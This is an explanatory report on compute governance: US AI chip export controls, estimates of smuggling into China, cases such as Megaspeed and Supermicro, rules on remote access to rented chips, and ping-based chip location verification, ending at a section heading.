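# Verifying controls on AI computing power, and what open-weight models and distillation do to them

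## What compute controls are and what checking them would have to show

Compute controls are rules about who may buy, hold or use the computing power that AI runs on. *Compute* is the amount of calculation available or used, which depends on how many chips there are, how fast they work and how long they run. The United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China since October 2022. Some laws attach duties to models trained with more than a set amount of compute, and several treaty proposals would forbid training above a cap. None of these rules is worth much without *verification*, which means gathering evidence that shows whether a party is complying.

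### Chips, models and weights

An AI chip is a processor for the parallel arithmetic that AI needs, such as Nvidia's H100 or Huawei's Ascend. Chips differ in speed, so analysts often convert a mixed stock of chips into *H100-equivalents*, the number of H100s with the same total computing speed. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling into China, bases the conversion on operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Companies install the chips by the thousand in data centres, which are industrial buildings with the power supply, cooling and fast internal networks that let many chips work on one job.

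A training run is the computation that turns data into a model. The model starts as a very long list of numbers, called *weights* or parameters, and the run adjusts them repeatedly until the model predicts its training data well. Running the trained model to produce answers is called *inference*. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the computation of a training run, but a popular service produces billions of answers.

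A model's weights are stored in a file, which the developer can keep on its own servers while selling access to the model, or publish so that anyone with enough hardware can run and modify it. A model whose weights are published is called an *open-weight model*. In *distillation*, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, which passes on ability without passing on the weights. Downloaded weights and model outputs don't go through customs.

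### Why governments chose compute

A government that wanted to steer AI could also try to control data, algorithms or skilled people. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for controlling hardware instead, based on four of hardware's properties.

Compute is *detectable*. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding networking and cooling, and a large data centre needs permits, a grid connection and up to several billion dollars. Compute is *excludable* because whoever holds a chip can unplug it or refuse to rent it out, and only one user can occupy it at a time, whereas anyone can copy a published dataset or algorithm. It is *quantifiable* because a regulator can count chips and measure their speed, their memory and the bandwidth between them. It also has a *concentrated supply chain*.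 In 2024 Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre AI processors. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactured most of the world's advanced AI chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines TSMC used to print their circuits with extreme ultraviolet light.

Sastry and colleagues rated the other ingredients, and the finished model, on the same properties:

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
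|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These ratings are judgements, not measurements. The "medium" rating for excluding people from a trained model covers both private and published weights, although a developer can cut a user off only if it has kept the weights private.

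The argument also depends on compute being important, and the evidence for that was strong. The compute used for notable AI systems had doubled about every six months, growing 350-million-fold in 13 years, and developers kept paying for it because larger runs reliably produced better models. Still, Sastry and colleagues called training compute only a rough proxy for what a model can do. Better algorithms achieve the same ability with less compute, and a small specialised model can be dangerous without needing a large cluster. Developers might also learn to spread training over many sites, which would make a run harder to detect.

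### How much computation a training run takes

There is a simple estimate for the size of a training run:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the total number of FLOP, or arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of *tokens*, the words and word fragments in the training data. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Passing the token through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how the parameter should change takes about four more.

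Training a model with 30 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes an estimated 6 × (3 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 2.7 × 10^24, FLOP. An H100 can do roughly 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If the run achieves 40 per cent of that rate, 1,000 H100s need about 78 days.

Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, and for these N is the number of *active* parameters. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 30 billion of them per token takes the same 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP to train on the same data. Anyone who put the full trillion into the formula would get 9 × 10^25, more than thirty times too much, and would place the model on the wrong side of the European Union's legal threshold of 10^25. An outsider therefore needs to know the number of active parameters and the number of training tokens, which developers often don't disclose. The formula covers the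 main pass over the data, but not abandoned experiments or later training on answers that the model generates itself.

### American chip export controls from 2022 to 2026

An export control requires a government licence to send goods, software or technology abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is in charge of export controls on chips.

On 7 October 2022 BIS barred sales to Chinese organisations of the chips most relevant to AI, and restricted the equipment and software for making such chips. The rule did not cover gaming chips. On 17 October 2023 BIS tightened the limits and widened their scope. Foreign subsidiaries of firms headquartered in China now need a licence too, wherever they operate, which matters a good deal for verification because the requirement depends on the company's headquarters and not on its location. Later rule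 changes left doubt about whether that requirement had survived, which BIS settled in guidance of 31 May 2026. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that the requirement remains in full force ("D:5" is the American list of countries under arms embargo, which includes China). All later rules still build on those of 2022 and 2023.

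The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was far more ambitious. The outgoing Biden administration set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, and BIS added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed-weight models, meaning models whose weights had not been published. This control did not cover open-weight models. In May 2025, days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Twelve months later, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by the audit office of Congress, found that the rule was still legally in effect because the Commerce Department had not rescinded it. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, BIS removed most of the rule on 19 November 2026, including the classification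 for model weights, in the same document that introduced licences for data centres abroad that rent substantial compute to Chinese companies.

Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to fit under the 2023 limits. China had imported almost $18 billion worth of them, about 220,000 H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's count, when the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement in April 2025. Washington lifted the restriction in July 2025, but sales did not resume because Beijing then restricted H20 imports.

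The H200 is a much stronger chip. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, cite an estimate that the H20 is six times less powerful. Until January 2026 BIS reviewed applications to sell the H200 to China under a presumption of denial. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that with case-by-case review for the H200 and anything below set limits on processing performance and memory bandwidth. The conditions are detailed:

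- Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker ships to customers in the United States.
- The sale may not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them.
- The buyer has to screen the people who use the chips remotely, and the applicant has to list remote users from China and seven other places.
- An independent American laboratory has to test the chips before export, though it may test a sample of each batch.

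Stronger chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, stay under the presumption of denial, and so do H200 sales to Chinese-headquartered firms outside China.

Chip deliveries to China then depended on Beijing as much as on Washington. Records from a House of Representatives committee list American approvals for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, all labelled "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, told Congress in July 2026 that only a very small quantity of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong. China allowed in the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, in August.

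Sales then picked up briefly. In its third quarter, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, to China. On 17 November it told analysts that its forecast included no more of these sales, and Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that shipments have ended. American law still allows licensed H200 sales to China, but Nvidia is no longer shipping any there.

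### Four facts a monitor might want

A government or treaty inspectorate checking whether a rival is keeping to a limit might ask how many chips exist and who holds them, where the chips are, what computation they did, and what model resulted. Evidence that answers one of these questions may not answer the next.

Factory output and sales records are a partial check on chip holdings. They can give a decent count of how many chips a manufacturer made and who first bought them, but they are weaker evidence of who has the chips now. A licence does not show that chips were delivered, as the 879,000 approvals of 2026 illustrate. Even delivery to the named buyer does not rule out *diversion*, the movement of controlled chips to a buyer or country for which they were not licensed.

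A chip's location also can't be inferred from its owner. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that ByteDance and Tencent may buy apparently up to 100,000 chips each under their American licences, but must keep most of them outside mainland China. If both bought the full amount, a list of Chinese-owned chips would differ from a list of chips in China by more than 100,000 because of these two companies alone. *Location verification*, which checks that a chip is in the country or site where it is supposed to be, can establish which chips are in China. It cannot show who is using them, because customers rent chips over the internet. Tang and Tran cite reports of Chinese-linked firms renting from cloud companies through intermediaries that hid the firms' identity.

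An inspector who knows that a building holds 1,000 H100s can calculate an upper limit on the computation they perform. Over 90 days, at full speed on 16-bit numbers, they can do at most about 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP. In *compute accounting*, an inspector compares this kind of ceiling with the computation the data centre's operator declares. But the ceiling roughly doubles if the operator uses 8-bit numbers, which the H100 handles about twice as fast, and it holds only if the inspector has found every chip. It also does not show what the chips were doing. The 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP could have gone to the example run above, with plenty to spare, or to three months of answering customers' questions.

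*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed twenty technical mechanisms for monitoring and enforcement and concluded that power use alone cannot separate AI training from other heavy computing such as climate simulation. Ansari found no published study of how often such monitoring would raise a false alarm. Software that also reads network traffic and chip activity has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy in cloud data centres whose operators cooperated, but nobody has tested it systematically against an operator who disguises the work. Meters inside the chip that count operations would be more direct, but Ansari rates them as still needing research. He cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough chips.

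Sastry and colleagues' claim that computing power is easy to measure, report and verify is right about a chip's capacity but doesn't fully extend to the work a chip has done. Ansari found that, for this work, the rules in the European Union, the United States and Britain all relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical check.

Even a perfect count of operations would not show what the resulting model can do. Two developers can spend the same 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP and get models of quite different ability because one has better data or algorithms. A distilled model's ability is even harder to infer from the count, since part of it comes from a teacher model whose training is in another developer's records. A monitor therefore has to test a model to learn what it can do, but the results give little evidence of which chips produced it or whether anyone smuggled them.

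### Preventing, delaying and limiting use

How much of this a monitor needs depends on what the control is for, and American policy has not been clear about that. Tang and Tran wrote that the H200 decision left open whether the United States wants to cap Chinese capability, slow its growth, or only shape the conditions under which it develops. Compute controls can aim to prevent a capability, delay it, or limit how widely anyone can use it, and each aim calls for a different test of success.

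Prevention is the most demanding aim. To keep a country or group from ever obtaining models with a certain ability, every route has to stay closed: smuggled chips, rented chips, domestically made chips, stolen or published weights, and distillation. A single leak of the weights defeats the control permanently. The monitor's count of chips has to be close to complete, because such a model could be trained in a single data centre that the monitor missed.

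A control meant to delay a rival can leak and still work. Sastry and colleagues described the American controls of 2022 this way, as an attempt to slow rivals' technological advance. The success of such a control is measured by how many months it delays the rival, which is hard to establish because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. A drawback is that each new condition gives the rival another reason to build its own chips, and Tang and Tran saw no sign that H200 sales had weakened China's push to do so.

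Limiting use means limiting the scale at which a model can run. Sastry and colleagues roughly estimate that a few dozen chips may be enough to run one copy of a large model, while serving a popular one takes thousands. A country that gets hold of a model's weights but has few chips can study the model and run it for selected tasks, but cannot use it across an economy or run millions of copies at once. A chip control can therefore limit use even if it fails completely at prevention. How much that is worth depends on the danger in question. Mass surveillance or a large automated workforce needs inference on a large scale, so a shortage of chips would constrain either one. Designing a pathogen might take only one copy and a patient user, so a limit on scale offers almost no protection against it.

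## How many controlled chips have reached China

Analysts use criminal charges and press investigations to estimate how many AI chips have been smuggled into China, because nobody has counted them. The estimates also depend on assumptions about smuggling that prosecutors and reporters missed. The most detailed estimate, which Epoch AI published in April 2026, has a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

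The median would be about 3 per cent of the world's AI compute, roughly what the American developer xAI had at the time. The width of the interval matters more, because a government would draw quite different conclusions about whether its export controls work from the bottom than from the top. Publicly alleged cases add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI puts that at a quarter of what China had imported legally or made itself, which implies a legal and domestic supply of about 1.2 million. Smuggled chips would then be about a fifth of China's AI compute at the bottom of the interval, a third at the median and more than half at the top.

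### Counting chips as they leave the legal supply chain

Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways, by looking at where they leave the legal supply chain and at the buyers they reach in China. For the first estimate, it collected twelve allegations from 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts it knew had failed. The smallest case involves a college student with six A100s, an older Nvidia chip. Together the cases come to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The cases involving the server maker Supermicro and the cloud company Megaspeed make up almost 90 per cent of that total.

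Epoch AI then corrected this figure downwards, because some of the chips may never have reached China and some allegations may be false, and upwards, because most smuggling probably never comes to light. A simplified version of the calculation, using the middle of each range, goes like this:

- Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the 141,000 H100-equivalents in the Supermicro case reached China. The midpoint is about 106,000.
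- For Megaspeed it assumes anything from none to all of 111,000, which gives about 55,000.
- The other ten cases add about 30,000, for a sum of 191,000.
- Epoch AI's median for the accuracy of the reporting is 80 per cent, which leaves about 153,000.

The last step is to divide by the *detection rate*, the share of smuggled compute that turns up in public allegations. Epoch AI's central value is 25 per cent, in a range from 10 to 80:

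153,000 ÷ 0.10 = 1,530,000

153,000 ÷ 0.25 = 612,000

153,000 ÷ 0.80 = 191,000

The same cases therefore imply eight times as much smuggling at one end of the range as at the other. Epoch AI's full simulation, which repeatedly draws random values for every uncertain input, produced a median of 530,000 for this route and an interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. The detection rate alone accounts for nearly all of that width. (A note in the same study puts the top of the range at 60 per cent, not 80. That would raise the low figure above to 255,000.)

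No direct evidence supports the 25 per cent detection rate. Epoch AI borrowed it from research on other crimes, where detection rates are about 25 per cent for tax evasion and 33 per cent for corporate fraud. It argues that the rate for chips should be higher than for drugs, because investigators who catch a repeat offender can also reconstruct earlier shipments. That seems reasonable, but American enforcement was limited. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security in Washington, compares the likely profits from three reported smuggling cases, $140 million, with BIS's annual budget for enforcing all export controls, $55 million. Because two cases dominate the list, one undiscovered scheme the size of Supermicro's would affect the estimate more than dozens of small dealers would.

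### Counting chips on the Chinese market

The second method multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells in a year. Selling controlled chips is not illegal in China, so dealers advertise and reporters can find them. Epoch AI, which used this method, cites a Wall Street Journal investigation that found more than 70 dealers in 2024 and a New York Times investigation that found nearly 100.

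The number of dealers is easier to estimate than how many chips each one sells. Epoch AI assumed there were 38 to 150 dealers in 2024, and 20 to 200 in 2025, when there was less reporting. It assumed each dealer sold between 204 and 12,000 chips a year, a range whose top is almost sixty times its bottom. The geometric means of the 2024 ranges are about 75 dealers and 1,600 chips per dealer, which gives 120,000 chips. Epoch AI also assumed that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through dealers and that buyers arrange the rest themselves, which would bring the 2024 total to about 146,000.

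Epoch AI allowed for much larger dealers from April to July 2025, when the US had blocked H20 sales to China. The Financial Times had reported more than $1 billion of smuggled chips in those months, almost $400 million of it from one seller. Epoch AI's median estimate for the market route as a whole is 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch AI combined the two estimates by averaging their simulated values, giving more weight to the estimate from diversion cases because indictments contain specific quantities. The combined median of 660,000 is still closer to the market figure. This is because both distributions have a long tail of very high values, and averaging a typical value from one with a very high value from the other gives a high result.

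Averaging also narrows the interval. The combined lower bound of 290,000 is above the lower bound of either route. This narrowing is justified if the two routes' errors are independent, but the routes share evidence. Five of the twelve diversion cases are also in the market data, and some of the chips the Financial Times described may be the same ones that prosecutors allege passed through Supermicro. The true uncertainty is therefore probably somewhat wider than the published interval.

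### The rival estimates

CNAS estimated smuggling for 2024 only. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, took the CNAS figure and projected it through 2025. Epoch AI set their results beside its own, with 90 per cent intervals:

| Estimate | Years | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
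| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.29 million) |
| CNAS and ChinaTalk | both | 378,000 (191,000–1.01 million) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | both | 466,000 (211,000–1.09 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.59 million) |

Over the two years, Epoch AI's median estimate is 23 per cent higher than ChinaTalk's in number of chips but 47 per cent higher in computing speed. The second gap is wider because Epoch AI assumed that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, each more than twice as fast as an H100, while ChinaTalk assumed more H100s.

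The three estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk started from CNAS, Epoch AI took most of its market model from CNAS, and all three depend on the same few newspaper investigations. CNAS did make one check of its own, searching three Chinese online marketplaces. It found 132 listings for controlled chips and estimated from the sellers' claimed stock that about 100,000 H100s were on offer in December 2024. CNAS called these data patchy and likely unreliable, and two sellers can advertise the same chips.

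### Supermicro: an indictment

The US Justice Department charged several Supermicro employees with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers containing Nvidia chips. Prosecutors allege that the servers went to a front company, which passed most of them to China through brokers.

The indictment specifies the value of servers that reached China only for April and May 2025, when it was $510 million. At the same average price and mix of chips, that would be about 29,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 141,000 for the full $2.5 billion. For the rest, prosecutors argue that the front company could not have stored or used so many servers itself. That is a good reason to think that most of them went elsewhere, and Epoch AI's assumption of half to all of them follows from it. But it is an inference, and the charges were unproven when Epoch AI used them.

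### Megaspeed: a gap between two inventories

Megaspeed, a Singapore company founded in 2023, rents computing power to Chinese firms from data centres in Southeast Asia. By November 2025 it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs (AI chips), but Nvidia's inspections of its sites found servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000. Epoch AI, relying on Bloomberg's reporting, lists the difference of 50,000 as alleged diversion.

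The chips unaccounted for in a shortfall like this may be in China, but they could also be in a warehouse, in transit or with another buyer in the region. This is why Epoch AI's range for Megaspeed starts at zero.

ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department opened an inquiry in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and Commerce agents and Singapore's police checked Megaspeed's sites. The Justice Department then took over the lead in a criminal investigation. Newsday's article of the same title (2026) adds that Singapore has investigated possible false declarations about servers that went to Malaysia and may then have gone elsewhere. Malaysia is also investigating re-exports.

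Physical evidence of controlled chips in China emerged in November 2026. Two Chinese firms had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed's founder, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Free Malaysia Today, *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Taiwan's Gigabyte Probes Reports About Nvidia Server Found in China* (2026) identifies the equipment as a GB300 NVL72, a 72-GPU Blackwell rack assembled by the Taiwanese company Gigabyte. Gigabyte then traced the serial numbers of the servers reportedly found there to shipments it had made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026).

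If the reports are right, this is stronger evidence than a gap in an inventory, because it links particular machines in Shanghai to a recorded sale in another country. It also shows that Epoch AI's list of cases was incomplete, as one would expect, because the servers left Gigabyte during the period the estimate covers but became public knowledge seven months after the estimate was published. But a rack of 72 GPUs explains almost none of the 50,000 missing ones, and Gigabyte shipped the servers months after Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed.

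The United States has since put Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, Speedmatrix, on its trade blacklist, and the company that hosted its data centre has cut ties, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026). Blacklisting is an administrative decision that doesn't require proof in court. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that Megaspeed has announced an audit to account for all its restricted GPUs. The audit could show how many are missing, but probably not where they went.

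### What Nvidia's chief executive told the Senate

Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he regretfully believed smuggling was taking place, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). He explained that Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which build them into machines and sell those to data centres and cloud companies, and that chips can leak out anywhere along the way, according to the transcript in *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (Decoding Fox News, 2026).

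Huang (2026) gave no estimate of how many chips had leaked in his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*. He wrote that he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them, and that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips. He acknowledged that recent press reports had raised new questions and said Nvidia was still investigating. He also mentioned Fleet Intelligence, a new Nvidia technology for detecting smuggled chips, and conceded that no company could stop smuggling alone.

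Mollman reports that Huang, under questioning, explained why Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. He said Nvidia's staff got the impression during data centre inspections that Megaspeed did not want them to look at some of the boxes. Senator Elizabeth Warren had already attacked Huang's earlier claim that he had counted every one of Megaspeed's chips. If the inspectors left any boxes unopened, their count of 86,000 includes only what Megaspeed let them see. An inspector under an export licence or a treaty would have the same problem without a right to open everything.

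Huang's admission that smuggling happens carries some weight, since it goes against Nvidia's commercial interest. His belief about Megaspeed carries less, because Nvidia earned a great deal from those sales and could face penalties if it had known of any diversion.

### Renting chips that never move

The 86,000 chips that Nvidia did find raise another problem, because Megaspeed's business was renting computing power to Chinese companies. An engineer in Shanghai can log in to a data centre in Malaysia, upload data and code, train a model and download the weights. The chip stays at its licensed location, so neither customs officers nor anyone checking its location would find anything wrong. Epoch AI left such rented compute out of its estimate, which covers only chips that physically entered China.

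This was legal for years. BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing capacity over the internet was not subject to export controls, and confirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). As a result, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia could not receive an H100 without an American licence, but it could rent the same chip from a neighbouring company without one.

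Renting leaves the United States with more control than smuggling does. A cloud company keeps customer records and can end a contract, whereas a smuggled server keeps working for whoever has it. To control rentals, a government has to check who the customers are, which requires contracts and ownership records more than chip counts.

### The November 2026 rule

On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), that brings much of this rental under licence. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know the chips are for a data centre that will provide a significant volume of compute to companies headquartered in China, another country under an American arms embargo, or Macau, or to companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those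 places. BIS reviews applications case by case.

This part of the rule covers data centres "wherever located". *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) described the restriction as applying to data centres *in* embargoed countries. On that reading, it would not cover a Malaysian data centre with Chinese customers, which is the arrangement that prompted it.

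Morrison Foerster gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 has about 16,000 units, so the limit is around 750 H100s. Running at 40 per cent of full speed, that many chips would need about 104 days for the example training run of 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, and more than a year for a run at the European Union's threshold of 10^25. Mid-sized training runs on rented chips are therefore still possible under the rule, but the largest ones would be slow. The rule counts data centres that share resources over a network together, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work between them.

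The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. If a data centre starts to serve such companies above the threshold, its owner or operator needs a licence. Owners and operators that were already doing this before the rule came out have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions", so it is too early to know how many will comply. Morrison Foerster also says that BIS makes contestable claims about the legal status of earlier rentals.

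Commercial recommender systems, which choose what online shops and social media show their users, are exempt. This exemption could be hard to police, since the same chips can train a language model. The licence requirement also depends on what the seller or operator knows, so a customer who hides behind an intermediary may avoid it. BIS tries to limit this by requiring data centres and exporters to investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers.

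A separate part of the rule targets physical smuggling by requiring a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal, and the Commerce Secretary can add others. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if certain reports are filed. Licensing lets BIS examine the buyer before the chips leave. Congress is considering measures such as the Chip Security Act to track the chips after export.

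### What a chip count says about training

Epoch AI's interval is wide, but even its low estimate of 290,000 H100-equivalents is enough smuggled hardware for a very large training run. If all of them worked on training at 40 per cent of full speed, they could do about 9 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, more than 300 times the example run. For 660,000 the figure is 2 × 10^27. A better count would make it clearer how many such projects could go on at once and how many users Chinese companies could serve.

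But no single developer has all these chips. One dealer told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 to 300 at a time. The example run would take about 260 days on 300 H100s and about a month on 2,400, the size of the largest single order that CNAS describes. A national total also doesn't show how many of the chips share a fast network.

The total also doesn't show which chips trained a particular model. CNAS looked at 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025 whose hardware was known, and only two had been trained on Chinese chips. The other 20 show how much Chinese developers relied on foreign hardware, but that figure doesn't distinguish between smuggled chips, legally imported H20s and older stock. An investigator needs the developer's records, a witness or an inspection of the data centre to link a model to smuggled or rented chips, as with Moonshot's alleged use of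 Blackwells.

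## Measuring which country a chip is in: the Chip Security Act

BIS depends on trade data, intelligence, tips, companies' own disclosures and some visits abroad to find diverted chips after export. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, writes in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that BIS has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require a reliable way to find out.

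### What the bill would require

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat who has designed computer chips, lead the House version. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS, the original bill would require high-performance AI chips to have "chip security mechanisms" before export, and exporters to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use.

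The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version of the Act in March 2026. Its main provision, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Commerce Secretary one year from enactment to require a security mechanism for every covered chip that is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism must allow "reliable verification" of whether the chip has been illegally diverted to a destination of concern, as far as is practicable with the techniques available on the day the law takes effect. The original deadline was 180 days, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

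The mechanism can be inspections of facilities, attestations by companies, or location signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). Any one of them is enough, and the Commerce Department decides which. An attestation is only a company's statement that its chips are where they should be, so if Commerce accepted attestations, companies could comply without anyone measuring where the chips are.

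Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, also notes that the text describes the inspections as "periodic", which does not require them to be random or at short notice. An operator could therefore have time to move things before the inspectors arrive.

The mechanism in the committee's version of the bill only has to verify a chip's location. It does not have to include *geofencing*, which would make the chip stop working outside a permitted area. As Transformer points out, the bill also doesn't require backdoors or *kill switches*, which would let someone turn a chip off remotely. A chip found in Shanghai would therefore keep working, and the discovery would lead to an investigation.

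Foster has wanted to go further than the Act. In 2025 he told Reuters he planned a bill to track chips and prevent unlicensed ones from starting up. In November 2026 he said he would introduce stricter legislation in the new year to require a licence to operate advanced chips.

The requirement would also apply only to chips exported or transferred after the rules take effect, so it would do little about the hundreds of thousands of chips that smugglers have probably already taken into China.

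### From a separate bill to the defence bill

Congress passes a defence authorisation act almost every year, which makes it attractive to attach bills that might otherwise stall. In August 2025, Huizenga drafted *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* to add the Chip Security Act to that year's defence bill. He tried again in June 2026 with an amendment that would have Commerce first assess the possible mechanisms, in consultation with the public.

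The Senate took up the idea in July. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reports that the Senate's defence bill would include the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act. Within days, Beijing called the curbs a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). In Washington, the R Street Institute complained that using the defence bill was inhibiting debate on a new kind of export control (*The Export Control Cascade Part 2*, 2026).

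On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). On 8 December a senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that it includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. Chris McGuire, a former White House official cited in the article, says the bill would ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and make Commerce require licences for remote access to AI chips. None of this was law at that point, but the House could vote on the bill as early as that week.

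### How a delay becomes a distance

*Ping-based location verification* is the option that measures something. It relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers quickly can't be far away. The check goes like this:

1. The people running the system set up a server, called a *landmark*, at a place they know. They also keep a record of where each chip should be.
2. The landmark sends the chip a *challenge*, a fresh random number, and starts a clock.
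3. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the signature back. Nobody can prepare the answer in advance, because nobody knows the number before the landmark sends it.
4. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature. If it is valid, the reply came from the holder of that chip's key, after the challenge went out.
5. Half the delay, multiplied by the speed of the signal, is the greatest distance at which the chip can be.

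Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. For a chip that answers in 10 milliseconds, the limit is

(10 ÷ 2) × 200 = 1,000 km

The calculation also works in the other direction. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, and a signal needs at least

2 × 2,600 ÷ 200 = 26 milliseconds

to get there and back. If a landmark in Singapore receives a valid answer after 10 milliseconds, the chip is not in Shenzhen. A better computer at the other end would not help, since the limit comes from physics.

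The figure of 200 km per millisecond assumes that the signal travels through fibre. Radio signals travel faster, at close to the speed of light in a vacuum, which is about 300 km per millisecond. A bound that holds for every kind of link has to use this higher speed. The 10-millisecond answer then puts the chip within 1,500 km, while an answer from Shenzhen would take at least about 17 milliseconds. The conclusion for Singapore still holds, but with a smaller margin.

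The method is better at ruling out countries than at identifying the one a chip is in, because it only places the chip within a circle around the landmark, and that circle can cross borders. The data centres of Johor, in Malaysia, are a short drive from Singapore, and 20 km of fibre adds only 0.2 milliseconds to the round trip. Ordinary network delays are larger than that, so the check would have trouble telling whether a chip was in Malaysia or Singapore. This hardly matters for a control aimed at China, but it would matter for a licence that named a particular building. The check is more demanding close to China. Hanoi is roughly 150 km from the Chinese border, so a chip's reply would have to reach a landmark there within about 1.5 milliseconds to rule out that the chip was in China.

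### False alarms from slow networks

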